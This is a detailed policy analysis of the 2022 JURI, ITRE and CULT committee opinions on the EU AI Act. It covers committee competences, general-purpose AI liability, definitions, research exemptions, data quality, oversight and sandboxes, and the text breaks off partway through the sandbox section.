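# The 2022 opinions of the European Parliament's Legal Affairs, Industry and Culture committees on the AI Act

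## What were the three committees asked to do, and which parts of the AI Act were theirs?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, then had to agree on a text. Parliament does most of its legislative work in committees, and it put two in charge of the AI Act: Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). Between June and September 2022, three other committees adopted formal opinions on the proposal: Legal Affairs (JURI), Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE), and Culture and Education (CULT). Such an opinion is a set of amendments that one committee sends to the committee responsible for a law.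 JURI, ITRE and CULT were "associated committees", which have stronger rights than ordinary opinion-giving committees.

### The Commission's proposal

The Commission's proposal tied obligations to the risk an AI system poses. Article 5 banned a short list of practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of live remote biometric identification in public places (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features). Article 52 required disclosure for certain systems, so that people would know when they were dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most other systems faced no new duties, though Article 69 encouraged firms to adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

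Most of the text concerned high-risk systems, which firms could sell only if the systems met a set of requirements. A system could be high-risk because it was a product already under EU safety law, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It could also be high-risk because its use appeared in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts. Within each area the Commission named particular uses. Under education, it listed systems that decide who gets into a school or training institution and systems that assess students. Recital 27, part of the explanatory preamble, limited the class to systems with a "significant harmful impact" on health, safety and fundamental rights.

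Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements, which covered risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Parliament later assigned several of these articles to different committees.

Most duties in the proposal fell on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The "user" was the person or organisation operating the system under their own authority, except for purely private use. A company that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and the employer that runs the software is a user. The job applicant is neither. The final Act replaced "user" with "deployer".

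### What an opinion can achieve

Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* allow three arrangements when more than one committee has an interest in a proposal. The text that follows is from the May 2023 edition (European Parliament, 2023). The 2022 opinions predate that edition, but the 2019 edition (European Parliament, 2019) already had the same rules under the same numbers and titles.

Rule 56 covers the ordinary opinion. A committee adopts amendments within its own field and delivers them by a deadline that the committee responsible sets. The committee responsible must vote on them but may reject them all, and it annexes the opinion to its report either way. A committee giving an ordinary opinion cannot then table its amendments in plenary, the sitting of the full Parliament. Its chair and its rapporteur, the member who drafts the text and steers it through, may attend the relevant meetings of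 the committee responsible as advisers.

Rule 57, the associated committee procedure, applies when a proposal falls almost equally within the competence of several committees or different parts of it belong to different committees. The Conference of Presidents, made up of Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups, decides whether to use it. The committees then agree on a timetable, and their rapporteurs must keep each other informed and try to agree on their texts. The chairs and rapporteurs also identify which parts of the proposal fall under "exclusive" or "shared" competence. If they cannot agree, any of the committees can take the matter to the Conference of Presidents.

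Where an associated committee has exclusive competence, the committee responsible "shall accept without a vote" the associated committee's amendments. If the committee responsible fails to respect that competence, the associated committee may table amendments directly in plenary. Where competence is shared, the committee responsible votes on the associated committee's amendments, and the associated committee may table any that are rejected in plenary.

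Rule 58, the joint committee procedure, is for important matters that committees cannot sensibly divide. The committees write one draft report, meet and vote together, and can exercise the rights of the committee responsible only when they act jointly. IMCO and LIBE worked on the AI Act this way, with Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as co-rapporteurs.

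Suppose an associated committee wants to change three parts of the AI Act. Its amendment to an article under its exclusive competence goes into the joint report automatically. Its amendment to a definition under shared competence needs a majority in IMCO and LIBE, but if it fails there, it can still be put to a vote in plenary. If IMCO and LIBE reject its amendment adding a use to Annex III, where it has no competence, the amendment goes no further unless a political group or enough individual members take it up.

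Exclusive competence settles only what the committees send to plenary, and the full Parliament can still vote the amendments down. The sanction for ignoring it is also fairly mild. Parltrack, a website that archives Parliament's records, has an interpretation of an older version of the rule, under which the lead committee's decisions stayed valid even when it had disregarded an associated committee's rights. The associated committee's remedy was to go to plenary itself. In negotiations with the Council, Parliament's rules guarantee places for the lead rapporteurs and the political groups' representatives, but they guarantee one for an associated committee's rapporteur only in conciliation, a late stage used if two readings have failed to produce a law.

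### The dispute over the lead

The committees disputed their roles for most of 2021, because the lead committee's rapporteur writes the first draft, brokers the compromises and then heads the team that negotiates with the Council. In June 2021 Parliament referred the proposal to IMCO alone. In response, LIBE asked for a joint procedure under Rule 58, JURI and ITRE each challenged IMCO's lead, and CULT asked for associated status, according to the minutes of a meeting of IMCO's coordinators (European Parliament, 2022). JURI had some claim to the subject, since it had prepared Parliament's 2020 resolution on the ethics of AI, which the Commission cited in its proposal.

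On the evening of 1 December 2021, after seven months of dispute, the group leaders agreed that IMCO and LIBE would share the lead, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021). The Conference of Presidents formally adopted the decision on 8 December, and it was announced in plenary on 16 December. The minutes of that sitting (European Parliament, 2021) list CULT, ITRE and JURI under Rule 57, while the Environment and Transport committees (ENVI and TRAN) were to give only ordinary opinions. LIBE and CULT got the roles they had asked for, but JURI and ITRE had wanted the lead and accepted a smaller role.

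### Which articles went to whom

Parliament does not appear to have published an article-by-article list. The plenary minutes give each committee's status but not how the text was divided. The fullest public account is *Highlights from the Past Week*, a January 2022 newsletter from eco, the German internet industry association, which drew partly on reporting by Politico. It lists subjects rather than article numbers, but most of its phrases match article titles in the Commission's proposal, which allows the following reconstruction.

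| Committee | Exclusive competence | Shared competence |
|---|---|---|
| JURI | Article 13 (transparency and information for users); Article 14 (human oversight); Article 52 (transparency obligations for certain AI systems); Article 69 (codes of conduct) | None reported |
| ITRE | Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity); Article 55 (measures for small-scale providers and users) | Article 3(1) (definition of an AI system); Article 10 (data and data governance); conformity, probably Article 43 (conformity assessment) |
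| CULT | None reported | Article 3(1) (definition of an AI system) |

JURI's share is the best supported. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) also gives the committee exclusive competence over transparency requirements and human oversight, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Axel Voss expects intense discussions in European Parliament* mentions "certain exclusive powers". The only source for ITRE's exclusive share is eco. The plenary minutes show that ITRE and CULT both had associated status, so Table.Media was probably just using loose wording when it grouped them with the committees that only give advice. The shared entries also rest on eco alone, which reports that ITRE would take part in negotiations on data governance, conformity and the definition of an AI system, and that CULT would help with the definition. "Conformity" is the least certain entry, because it could mean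 Article 43 alone or the whole chapter around it.

The amendments don't show which parts of the Act belonged to which committee, since a committee could propose changes well outside its own articles. JURI adopted 154 amendments and CULT 71. CULT reportedly had only a share in a single definition, yet it asked for changes to the banned practices and to Annex III. ITRE's rapporteur acknowledged going beyond the committee's remit. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) "focuses mainly" on ITRE's competences "but also broader issues" of innovation, research and sustainability.

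If eco's list is complete, much of what the three committees proposed had no special protection. JURI's wording on human oversight was guaranteed a place in the joint report, but its amendments on general-purpose AI (systems with widely applicable functions that others can build into their own products) needed a majority in IMCO and LIBE like any other amendments. CULT had no guaranteed text, although if it was defeated on the definition of an AI system, it could take the matter to plenary.

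### Rapporteurs, votes and a late start

All three committees had rapporteurs by mid-January 2022. CULT had chosen Marcel Kolaja in July 2021, during the dispute. ITRE had settled on Eva Maydell by 17 December, as Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported, and formally appointed her in January. JURI chose Axel Voss, who also followed the AI Act for his political group as a shadow rapporteur in LIBE, a lead committee to which JURI's opinion was addressed.

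| Committee | Rapporteur | Appointed | Vote on the opinion | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRE | Eva Maydell (European People's Party, Bulgaria) | 11 January 2022 | 14 June 2022 | 61–2–0 |
| CULT | Marcel Kolaja (Greens, Czechia) | 13 July 2021 | 15 June 2022 | 24–0–0 |
| JURI | Axel Voss (European People's Party, Germany) | 10 January 2022 | 5 September 2022 | 17–1–0 |

Agence Europe's *Eva Maydell's opinion report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022) gives the ITRE result. The other two results are on the last pages of the committees' opinions. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022) is dated 16 June, a day after the vote, and the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) is dated 12 September, a week after the vote. Cornelia Ernst of The Left cast the only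 vote against in JURI. Majorities this large suggest that the rapporteurs had settled most of the disagreements before the vote. JURI had many to settle, as its members had tabled some 600 amendments by late March.

IMCO and LIBE held their first joint debate on 25 January 2022, nine months after the Commission proposed the Act. By then the Council's rotating presidencies, first Slovenia and then France, had already circulated compromise texts covering Articles 1 to 15, which include the definition of an AI system and every requirement for high-risk systems.

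Parliament tried to make up the time. In January, eco reported, it planned a draft joint report by 5 April, opinions by 20 June, a vote in the lead committees on 29 September and a plenary vote on 9 November 2022. The rapporteurs for opinion had drafts ready in March, with Maydell's dated 3 March. Benifei and Tudorache's joint draft was about two weeks late. The European Parliament's *Draft Report* (2022) came out on 20 April with 309 amendments on what its explanatory statement calls "the points on which the co-Rapporteurs could easily agree", leaving the harder points for later. ITRE and CULT met the June deadline for opinions, but JURI missed it by eleven weeks.

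The lead committees did not vote until May 2023, and plenary followed on 14 June 2023, seven months later than planned. The competence dispute clearly delayed Parliament for most of 2021, but it explains the delay after January 2022 less well, because the committees already knew their roles by then. JURI's lateness does not explain much either, since its opinion was ready more than three weeks before the vote planned for September. The more likely cause is that the political groups still disagreed on many points.

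Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) cited the AI Act as an example of the delays that Parliament's new rules on committee conflicts were meant to prevent. Parliament later adopted changes to its procedure for such conflicts by 607 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *EP Rules of Procedure* (2023). The committees still had to resolve another dispute in December 2025, over which of them would lead on a package of amendments to the AI Act. Bertuzzi's *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* (2025) reported that IMCO and LIBE would lead jointly, the same outcome as four years earlier.

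## What did the Legal Affairs Committee propose, and who would answer for general-purpose AI?

The Commission based its rules for high-risk AI on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider has in mind. A program that ranks job applications is high-risk because its provider intends it for recruitment. General-purpose AI systems fit this scheme badly because a company that makes a system for translating text or answering questions may have no particular use in mind. The Commission's articles had no rules for such systems as a category, so it was unclear what obligations the original developer would have if another firm turned its system into a high-risk one.

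Eva Maydell, rapporteur for the Industry committee (ITRE), and Axel Voss, rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI), disagreed about the duties of a developer whose general-purpose system another company adapts for a high-risk use. Suppose a developer sells a system that answers questions about any text, and a recruitment firm adapts it to screen job applicants for employers. The adapted system is high-risk because Annex III lists the screening of applicants. Both rapporteurs treated the recruitment firm as the provider of the screening tool, with all the duties that follow.

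### ITRE's draft

Maydell's March draft left general-purpose systems outside the Act. In the version Parliament published with her justifications, Article 3(12a) defined them as "largely customizable" and therefore without an intended purpose. Under a new Article 28a, selling such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act. Anyone who used it for a regulated purpose, or built it into a system with such a purpose, would become the provider, whether or not the software was open source. Maydell argued that the developer of a system without an intended purpose could not fulfil Articles 9 to 15, because those requirements all depend on that purpose. She also did not want to stifle a young industry.

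Her argument works well for accuracy, since nobody can say how accurate a system must be without knowing the task. It works less well for data and documentation, because the developer knows what went into the model, while the recruitment firm would have had to account for training data it had never seen.

Maydell tried to deal with this by having developers share technical expertise with their customers and register their systems in an EU database. Neither duty was well drafted. Under Article 28a, developers "shall work with users", but Maydell wrote in her justification that she did not go as far as mandating the exchange. Her amendment to Article 60 replaced the planned database of high-risk systems with one for general-purpose systems. She left the separate duty to register high-risk systems in place, so the replacement was probably a mistake.

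Another of Maydell's amendments limited the recruitment entry in Annex III to systems intended for the "sole purpose" of recruitment or selection, which could have taken some screening tools out of the high-risk class. The recruitment firm's tool would still have counted as high-risk, but a general office assistant that also sorted applications might not have. Maydell argued that screening CVs against generic job requirements carries less risk than making the final decision to hire or fire someone. Europe.Table's *AI* (2022) covered the draft under the headline "ITRE rapporteur wants to weaken requirements".

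### Why ITRE dropped the subject

The committee dropped all of this without giving a reason. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), adopted in June, has no amendment on general-purpose AI. Its introduction still calls for "value chain responsibility", in a passage Maydell wrote for the March draft.

ITRE most likely dropped Article 28a because it narrowed its opinion to its own field, which did not cover that article. The draft had 126 amendments and the adopted opinion has 83. ITRE dropped nearly everything on the classification of high-risk systems, human oversight, users' duties, deepfakes and fines, as well as the "sole purpose" wording in Annex III. Most of what it kept concerns definitions, data, accuracy and cybersecurity, standards and conformity, and support for small firms.

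Politics may also have played a part. According to a European Parliament summary (2022), the lead rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, opposed exemptions in their April draft report, including one for general-purpose AI. A committee that wanted influence over the joint report had little to gain from insisting on such an exemption.

With Article 28a gone, ITRE left the example under the Commission's text. The recruitment firm would be the provider, and the developer would have no specific duty to help it or to register. ITRE did add one provision that could have helped the firm. Article 10(1b) would have let a provider using data collected or managed by a third party rely on that party's assurances about some aspects of the data's quality.

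### The Council changes direction

Maydell's draft had closely followed the Article 52a on general-purpose AI that the Council's Slovenian presidency proposed in November 2021. Both texts exempted the original developer and shifted responsibility to whoever gave the system a regulated purpose, and much of the wording of her Article 28a matches the presidency's.

By May 2022 the French presidency had changed course. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) replaced the old recital on general-purpose AI with an updated version nearer the front of the Act and added Articles 4a to 4c. Developers whose systems could serve high-risk uses would have to meet several of the high-risk requirements themselves. They would be exempt if they ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions and did so in good faith. According to Agence Europe's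 *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, member states discussed the text on 17 May, and its definition of general-purpose systems included open-source ones.

JURI voted almost four months after that meeting, and its definition is very close to the French one. Both cover systems that the provider intends to perform generally applicable functions. The two parliamentary committees differed partly because of timing. Maydell wrote her draft while the Council favoured an exemption, and JURI finished its opinion after the Council had abandoned it.

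### JURI's Article 23a

JURI held the developer and the adapter responsible together. Its new Article 23a, in the opinion that the European Parliament published in September, lists the circumstances in which someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system. They include putting one's own name on the system, substantially modifying it, and adapting a general-purpose system to a specific purpose. Normally the original provider then drops out and only has to supply information on request. The developer of a general-purpose system does not drop out. It has to:

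- meet the requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, instructions for use, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and design the system so that people can oversee it, if others may use it as a high-risk system (Articles 9, 10, 11, 13(2)-(3), 14(1) and 15);
- carry out a conformity assessment, draw up an EU declaration of conformity and monitor the system after its release;
- assess reasonably foreseeable misuse over the system's expected lifetime and take measures against it;
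- give the new provider the information it needs to comply.

In the example, the developer would have to examine its own training data for bias and document how it built the model. The recruitment firm would have to do the same kind of work for the screening tool, but could use the developer's documentation. The developer could not avoid its duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions, because JURI did not adopt the French opt-out. JURI also wanted the planned European Artificial Intelligence Board to monitor developers of general-purpose systems and hold regular talks with them.

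JURI's proposal gives the duties on data and documentation to the developer, who has the relevant knowledge, which Maydell's draft did not. Its weakness is that a general question-answering system could be used in recruitment, schools, courts or border control, and the developer would have to manage risks in all of them. JURI wanted developers to take into account the risks "specifically linked" to an adaptation, but they cannot always know about one in advance. It is also unclear whether the duties begin when the developer releases the system or only when somebody adapts it.

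The drafting had more serious faults. Article 23a(5) provides that third parties who supply software, "including general purpose application programming interfaces", are not providers. An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another over a network, and in 2022 developers such as OpenAI already sold access to their language models this way. If the developer in the example did this, it could argue that it was only supplying an API and had no duties under Article 23a(3). "Third parties" is probably best read as meaning resellers and hosting companies, since otherwise a developer could avoid its duties by selling access through an API. But the text does not settle the point, which would have been an immediate legal question for many of the largest systems.

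Article 23a(3)(d) makes a plainer error by citing the wrong point. It requires the developer to give information to the new provider "referred to in paragraph 1, point (d)", but point (d) covers people who sell open-source systems, while point (e) covers those who adapt general-purpose systems. Read literally, the article gives the recruitment firm no right to the information it needs most. The definitions are also inconsistent, because Article 3(1a) defines general-purpose systems by their functions, while recital 57a includes any marketed system that needs further training or somebody else's model. Agence Europe reported that Voss had told JURI in March that it should deal with definitions first.

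### Exemptions for open source and business software

JURI also proposed that the Act not apply to open-source AI until someone put the system into service or made it available for payment, including fees for hosting or technical support. Whoever sold the system or the support would then become the provider. To support this, JURI cited Commission research that open-source software adds €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP, and said it wanted AI developers to be able to work in the same way.

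The exemption conflicts with Article 23a when a system is both open-source and general-purpose. If the developer in the example had published its system for free, JURI's recital 57b would have passed all the provider's obligations to the recruitment firm, as the one putting the system into service. But Article 23a(3) keeps the original developer responsible after an adaptation and makes no exception for open source. An article takes precedence over a recital in EU law, so a volunteer project might have had duties that JURI apparently meant to spare it.

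JURI also exempted AI from Title III, which contains all the high-risk rules, if companies used it in a "strictly business-to-business environment". Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022) named this exemption and one for research as main features of the opinion. The business exemption would have covered little in practice, because it applied only to systems that posed no risk of harm to health, safety or the environment and no risk of adverse impact on fundamental rights. Most systems in Annex III are there because they pose such risks. The recruitment firm sells its tool to other businesses, but the tool would stay under Title III because it affects applicants' rights. A more realistic concern than the exemption's breadth is that companies would have decided for themselves whether they met the condition.

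JURI proposed extending the Act to military AI by deleting the Commission's exclusion for systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. It gave no reason for the deletion and left recital 12, which explained the exclusion, unchanged. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the deletion might have had little practical effect, but it would have invited lawsuits over where the EU's authority ended.

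JURI proposed narrowing the Act's reach over foreign companies. The Commission wanted to cover any provider or user outside the EU if the system's output was used in the EU. JURI added the conditions that the output must put the environment or people physically present in the EU at risk, and that the company must have permitted the use, known of it or had reason to expect it.

### Principles, transparency and human oversight

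A new Article 4a set out general principles for all AI systems, including those outside the high-risk class. JURI took them from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had advised the Commission. It referred to the group's "seven key requirements" but left out accountability and listed only six: human control, technical safety, privacy and sound handling of data, transparency, fair treatment without discrimination, and the good of society and the environment.

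JURI wrote that everyone operating AI "shall respect" the principles, but the duty had little force. Providers and users of high-risk systems would satisfy it by meeting the requirements that already applied to them. For all other systems, JURI only "strongly encouraged" compliance through standards and voluntary codes of conduct. A company that adopted such a code would have to name at least one person to monitor it internally.

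The law firm Burges Salmon thought the principles would give industry some guidance, but found them high-level and doubted what voluntary codes would achieve. It also noted that "transparency" in Article 4a includes traceability, which the rules for high-risk systems cover in the article on logging rather than the one on transparency. The firm expected companies to look closely at such differences. Its criticism is fair, though the vagueness mattered less while nobody could enforce the principles against ordinary systems.

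JURI had exclusive competence over transparency for high-risk systems, and its changes here were more concrete. The Commission wanted users to be able to interpret a system's output. JURI wanted providers to use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make the output interpretable, so that users could explain decisions to the people affected. Instructions would have to state how far the system could explain its decisions and, where appropriate, give examples of situations in which nobody should use it. JURI also softened some duties, for instance by requiring instructions to be complete only "to the extent possible".

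JURI took a similar approach to human oversight. Overseers would need the authority to do their job and enough AI literacy, which JURI made a general duty in a separate article. But they would only have to "sufficiently understand" a system's capacities and limits, not "fully understand" them as the Commission had proposed. This change was sensible, since nobody fully understands a large neural network. The change to the stop button is harder to defend. JURI required the system to halt in a safe state, except where human interference would increase the risks or "negatively impact the performance". Stopping a system nearly always affects its performance, so a provider could have used this exception to avoid building a working stop function.

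JURI also proposed duties for users, such as employers using the screening tool. They would have had to assess the risks of their own use, as far as they controlled the system, and keep its logs for at least six months where technically feasible.

### Chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes

JURI wanted the Article 52 notice for chatbots and similar systems to also state, where relevant, which functions use AI, whether a human oversees them, who is responsible for the decision, and how to object or go to court. It also wanted companies to get people's consent before processing their data for emotion recognition or for sorting by biometric features, where the Commission had asked only for notice.

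JURI both widened and narrowed the Commission's rule on deepfakes. It added text to the list of images, audio and video, and asked for the name of the person who made the content whenever possible. But it limited deepfakes to content that shows people saying or doing things they never said or did, without their consent, while the Commission's definition also covered objects, places and events. JURI's wording would require a label on a fabricated speech by a minister but not on a fabricated picture of an explosion with nobody in it. Films, games and satire would need only a notice that did not spoil the work.

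### A stronger AI Board

Much of JURI's enforcement system resembles the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. That is a little surprising, because Voss said in an interview that he feared the GDPR would limit the supply of good data for AI (Mangin, *AI Act, Axel Voss fears impact of GDPR*).

The Commission had planned the AI Board as an advisory body that it would chair. JURI proposed making the Board independent, with its own legal personality and secretariat, and having the Commission share the chair with a member state's representative. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, would be an observer without the vote that the Commission had planned for the office. Within three years of the Act starting to apply, the Commission would have to consider whether an EU agency should take over from the Board.

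Each country would have one supervisory authority. In a cross-border case, the authority where the company had its central administration would take the lead, and if authorities seriously disagreed, the Board would issue a binding decision within three months. This would have helped prevent the same system from being legal in one country and illegal in another. But the text was unfinished. The provision giving the Board power to bind authorities refers to Article 59a(6), although Article 59a has only five paragraphs. JURI also deleted the definition of "national competent authority" but kept using the term.

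JURI proposed that providers report serious incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours of learning of them, instead of the Commission's 15 days. The GDPR sets the same 72-hour limit for data breaches. Providers would not have to file a second report if another EU law already required one. Authorities would get warnings sooner, but the reports would often be incomplete, since it can take longer than three days to work out whether an AI system caused an accident.

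### Rights for people affected by AI

The Commission's proposal imposed duties on providers and users of AI but gave the people they use it on no right to complain. JURI proposed adding the category of "affected person" and four articles, 69a to 69d. Anyone who believed that a provider or user had breached their rights under the Act could complain to a supervisory authority, which would have to send a preliminary response within three months and decide within six. If the authority failed to act, the person could take it to court. Consumer organisations could also bring collective actions.

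The article on remedies confusingly lists repair, replacement, price reduction and contract termination as remedies against a supervisory authority's decision, although customers claim these from sellers. It also cites Article 68a for deadlines that JURI had put in 69a, and the complaints article cites 68b for the court remedy in 69b.

The right to an explanation in Article 69c is the most ambitious of the four. On learning of a decision based on an AI system's output, the person subject to it would receive a clear account of the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the input data. The right would apply to all AI systems under the Act, not only high-risk ones. JURI accepted in a recital that some systems cannot generate explanations for their decisions, and asked only that this be stated clearly.

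The right in Article 69c might have done little for the rejected job applicant, though, because it covered only decisions that produce "legal effects", and an employer who turns someone down arguably does not change their legal position. The GDPR also covers automated decisions that affect a person in a similarly significant way. JURI used comparable wording, "legal or otherwise significant effects", in its article on human oversight, but not in Article 69c.

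## What did the Industry and Culture committees propose on innovation and education?

Apart from general-purpose AI, the Industry committee's opinion mostly concerned making the Act workable for industry. The Culture committee's most concrete changes concerned schools, although Kolaja wanted the committee to go much further.

The Commission had already classed a secondary school's use of software to mark essays as high-risk. The Industry committee's amendments would have changed what the software's provider and the school had to do, and the Culture committee's would have brought more of the school's software under the same rules.

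### ITRE's definition of AI

The Commission's definition covered software that both used a technique listed in Annex I and generated outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people had set. Besides machine learning, Annex I included "statistical approaches" and search and optimisation methods, which many ordinary programs use.

Maydell preferred the definition of AI used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include the United States, Japan and most EU countries. In her March draft, she argued that companies should not face one definition inside the EU and another outside it. She also thought the OECD's wording was narrower and less likely to cover software that was not really AI. She described the definition as a shared competence of ITRE, which confirms that part of eco's list.

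ITRE adopted most of this. Its opinion, published in June, defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that can, with varying levels of autonomy, produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The committee removed the reference to Annex I that Maydell's draft had kept in the definition.

The resulting definition was probably no narrower. Without the list of techniques, autonomy mainly separates AI from other software. ITRE defined autonomy as interpreting input and pursuing set objectives "without being limited to such instructions". That would exclude a spreadsheet that adds up marks but include software that has learned to mark from thousands of old essays. However, the definition referred to "varying levels" of autonomy and set no minimum, so a simple statistical forecast could still have qualified. ITRE also kept Annex I and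 the Commission's power to update it, even though the definition no longer depended on that annex.

The committee fixed one gap in Maydell's draft, which had followed the OECD in leaving out "content" and would have cast doubt on whether the Act covered systems that write text or make pictures. The committee put the word back in the article but forgot to do so in recital 6.

CULT was also reported to share competence over the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), its only reported special right. In *The AI Act from the CULT perspective*, Kolaja had listed the definition among the subjects of his draft, but the adopted opinion did not amend it.

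### Exemptions for research

All three committees wanted to protect research. Maydell accepted that the Commission's rules applied only once a system was on the market, and presented her research exemption as a clarification. Under ITRE's adopted Article 2(5a), the Act would not affect research unless it led to a system's release or use, and researchers could not violate the fundamental rights of the people affected. The committee also added Article 2(5b), which was not in the draft, to exempt systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research "in the general interest of the Union", along with their output.

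JURI's Article 2(3a), in the opinion that the European Parliament published in September, exempted testing and development as well as research, but only before release and only if the work respected fundamental rights and EU law. JURI also proposed letting the Commission specify the exemption in delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a law, and asked the AI Board for guidance.

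Suppose a university develops the essay-marking software. Both committees exempt the researchers while they test it on old essays. Once a school uses the marks for real, the university has arguably put the system into service, which would end the exemptions in JURI's opinion and ITRE's Article 2(5a). ITRE's Article 2(5b) might still apply if the university's only purpose was scientific, even though students' grades now depended on the software. ITRE attached no condition on fundamental rights to that paragraph and did not explain what counts as the general interest of the Union. Article 2(5b) is therefore the riskiest research exemption for the people in an experiment.

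CULT's version, in Article 2(4a), had no conditions, but it covered only academic research, so a company's laboratory could not have relied on it.

### Data quality

The Commission wanted the data for training and testing high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". ITRE rewrote Article 10(3) so that providers would use their "best possible efforts" to ensure that data were relevant, representative and appropriately vetted for errors. It dropped completeness, which providers were still to check under Maydell's draft.

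Maydell argued that an error-free data set is not feasible, and that requiring one could give users a false sense of a system's reliability. Data can also have gaps and still be valuable. She was right about the Commission's article, because any large collection of marked essays contains some marks that other teachers would dispute, and the article, read literally, would have prevented anyone from using such a collection for training. The Commission's own recital 44 was milder and said that data should be "sufficiently" relevant, representative, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

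ITRE could have moved that qualification into the article, but it chose to judge providers by their efforts instead. The objection that this weakens protection is a good one. If most of the essays came from native speakers and the software marked immigrants' children too low, the provider could reply that it had tried to find better data. The authority would then have to show that the effort was inadequate, whereas under the Commission's text it would only have to show that the data were unrepresentative. Representative data are hard to get but, unlike error-free data, not impossible.

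ITRE would have given providers a further defence in Article 10(1) by requiring them to meet the quality criteria only as far as technically feasible. But it also asked them to be open about why the data were originally collected and to look for harmful biases from feedback loops, in which a system's output becomes its later input. The committee rejected Maydell's proposal to remove breaches of Article 10 from the highest class of fines. ITRE's Recital 44 was muddled because the committee wanted data that were both "free of errors" and vetted for errors.

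### Accuracy and security

Article 15 was one of two articles that ITRE reportedly controlled alone, so the committee's drafting mattered more here than elsewhere. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no method for measuring it. A provider of essay-marking software, for example, could count how often the software gives exactly the same grade as a teacher or how often it comes within one grade, and the second measure would make it look much more accurate.

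Maydell proposed a common European benchmarking authority to deal with this, either as a new institute or as part of the AI Board. It would be modelled on France's national measurement laboratory and a software metrics group in the United States. By June the proposal was only for the Board to bring together national measurement and benchmarking bodies and issue non-binding guidance. The opinion's introduction, carried over from the draft, still calls for a "common European authority on benchmarking". Buyers could have compared a provider's figures against the guidance, but the provider could have kept using its own measure.

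The Industry committee (ITRE) was stricter on security than its rapporteur, Maydell. It wanted high-risk systems to follow "security by design and by default", meaning that protection is built in from the start and switched on when the system is delivered. Maydell's draft said that technical solutions "may" include measures against attacks such as poisoned training data. ITRE changed "may" back to the Commission's "shall" and added tampering with pre-trained components and attacks on confidential information to the list.

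However, ITRE rewrote Article 15(1) to say that systems "should" achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity. EU laws use "shall" for obligations and normally keep "should" for recitals. The next sentence of ITRE's text refers to "these requirements", so ITRE probably meant the levels to be binding, but a provider could have argued otherwise.

### Registering each use

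Under the Commission's proposal, only providers would have had to register systems in its planned public database. The Industry committee's Article 51(1b) would have required users to register too, with a new entry for each high-risk use. A school, for example, would have had to register its marking software before using it, and register again if it later used software to select applicants. Parents could then have found out which schools used such systems, which a list of products would not have shown.

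The duty had no exception for small organisations, which is surprising in an opinion so concerned with the burden on them. ITRE also did not say what information users had to enter. The annex on registration data was written for providers, and ITRE left it unchanged.

A separate amendment would require proof that a system from outside the EU had met all the Act's obligations at every stage, including design and training, before it could enter the database or the EU market. Developers inside the EU had to meet the same obligations but did not face this special burden of proof.

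### Help for small firms

Maydell cited Commission estimates that a small or medium-sized firm would pay about €9,500 to €14,500 in compliance and assessment costs for high-risk AI, excluding consultants and internal costs. Article 55 of the Commission's proposal already offered small providers priority access to regulatory sandboxes, information and lower assessment fees. ITRE proposed extending this help to medium-sized firms and start-ups, though they had to be established in the EU to get priority access. Fees would also reflect a firm's stage of development and the demand for its product. The Commission would regularly review the costs, work with member states to lower them "where possible" and report to Parliament and the Council.

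The adopted opinion dropped some of the more valuable relief for small firms in Maydell's March draft. The draft would have directed existing funds towards their compliance costs, let them submit simpler documentation if an authority approved, and given them a month to supply missing information before being fined. The adopted Article 55 would have helped firms understand the rules and perhaps pay lower fees, but it did not reduce the requirements for high-risk systems.

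### The EU sandbox programme

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop and test a system under supervision for a limited time before release. The Commission's proposal let national authorities, or the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU institutions, decide whether to set one up. Maydell called sandboxes one of her biggest priorities and wanted a programme "centrally run by the Commission", so that companies could not pick the easiest country.

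ITRE gave national authorities a larger role than she had. Under its Article 53, they would establish sandboxes with the Commission. But the same paragraph puts sandboxes under the "direct supervision and guidance" of the Commission and then gives the Commission only a "complementary role", helping countries with less experience. It is unclear who would have decided if the Commission and a national authority disagreed about a test.

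For a start-up, the programme in Annex IXa would have worked roughly like this:

- It applies under criteria that have to be transparent and competitive, a condition that ITRE added to the draft. If it meets them and is established in the EU, it gets priority.
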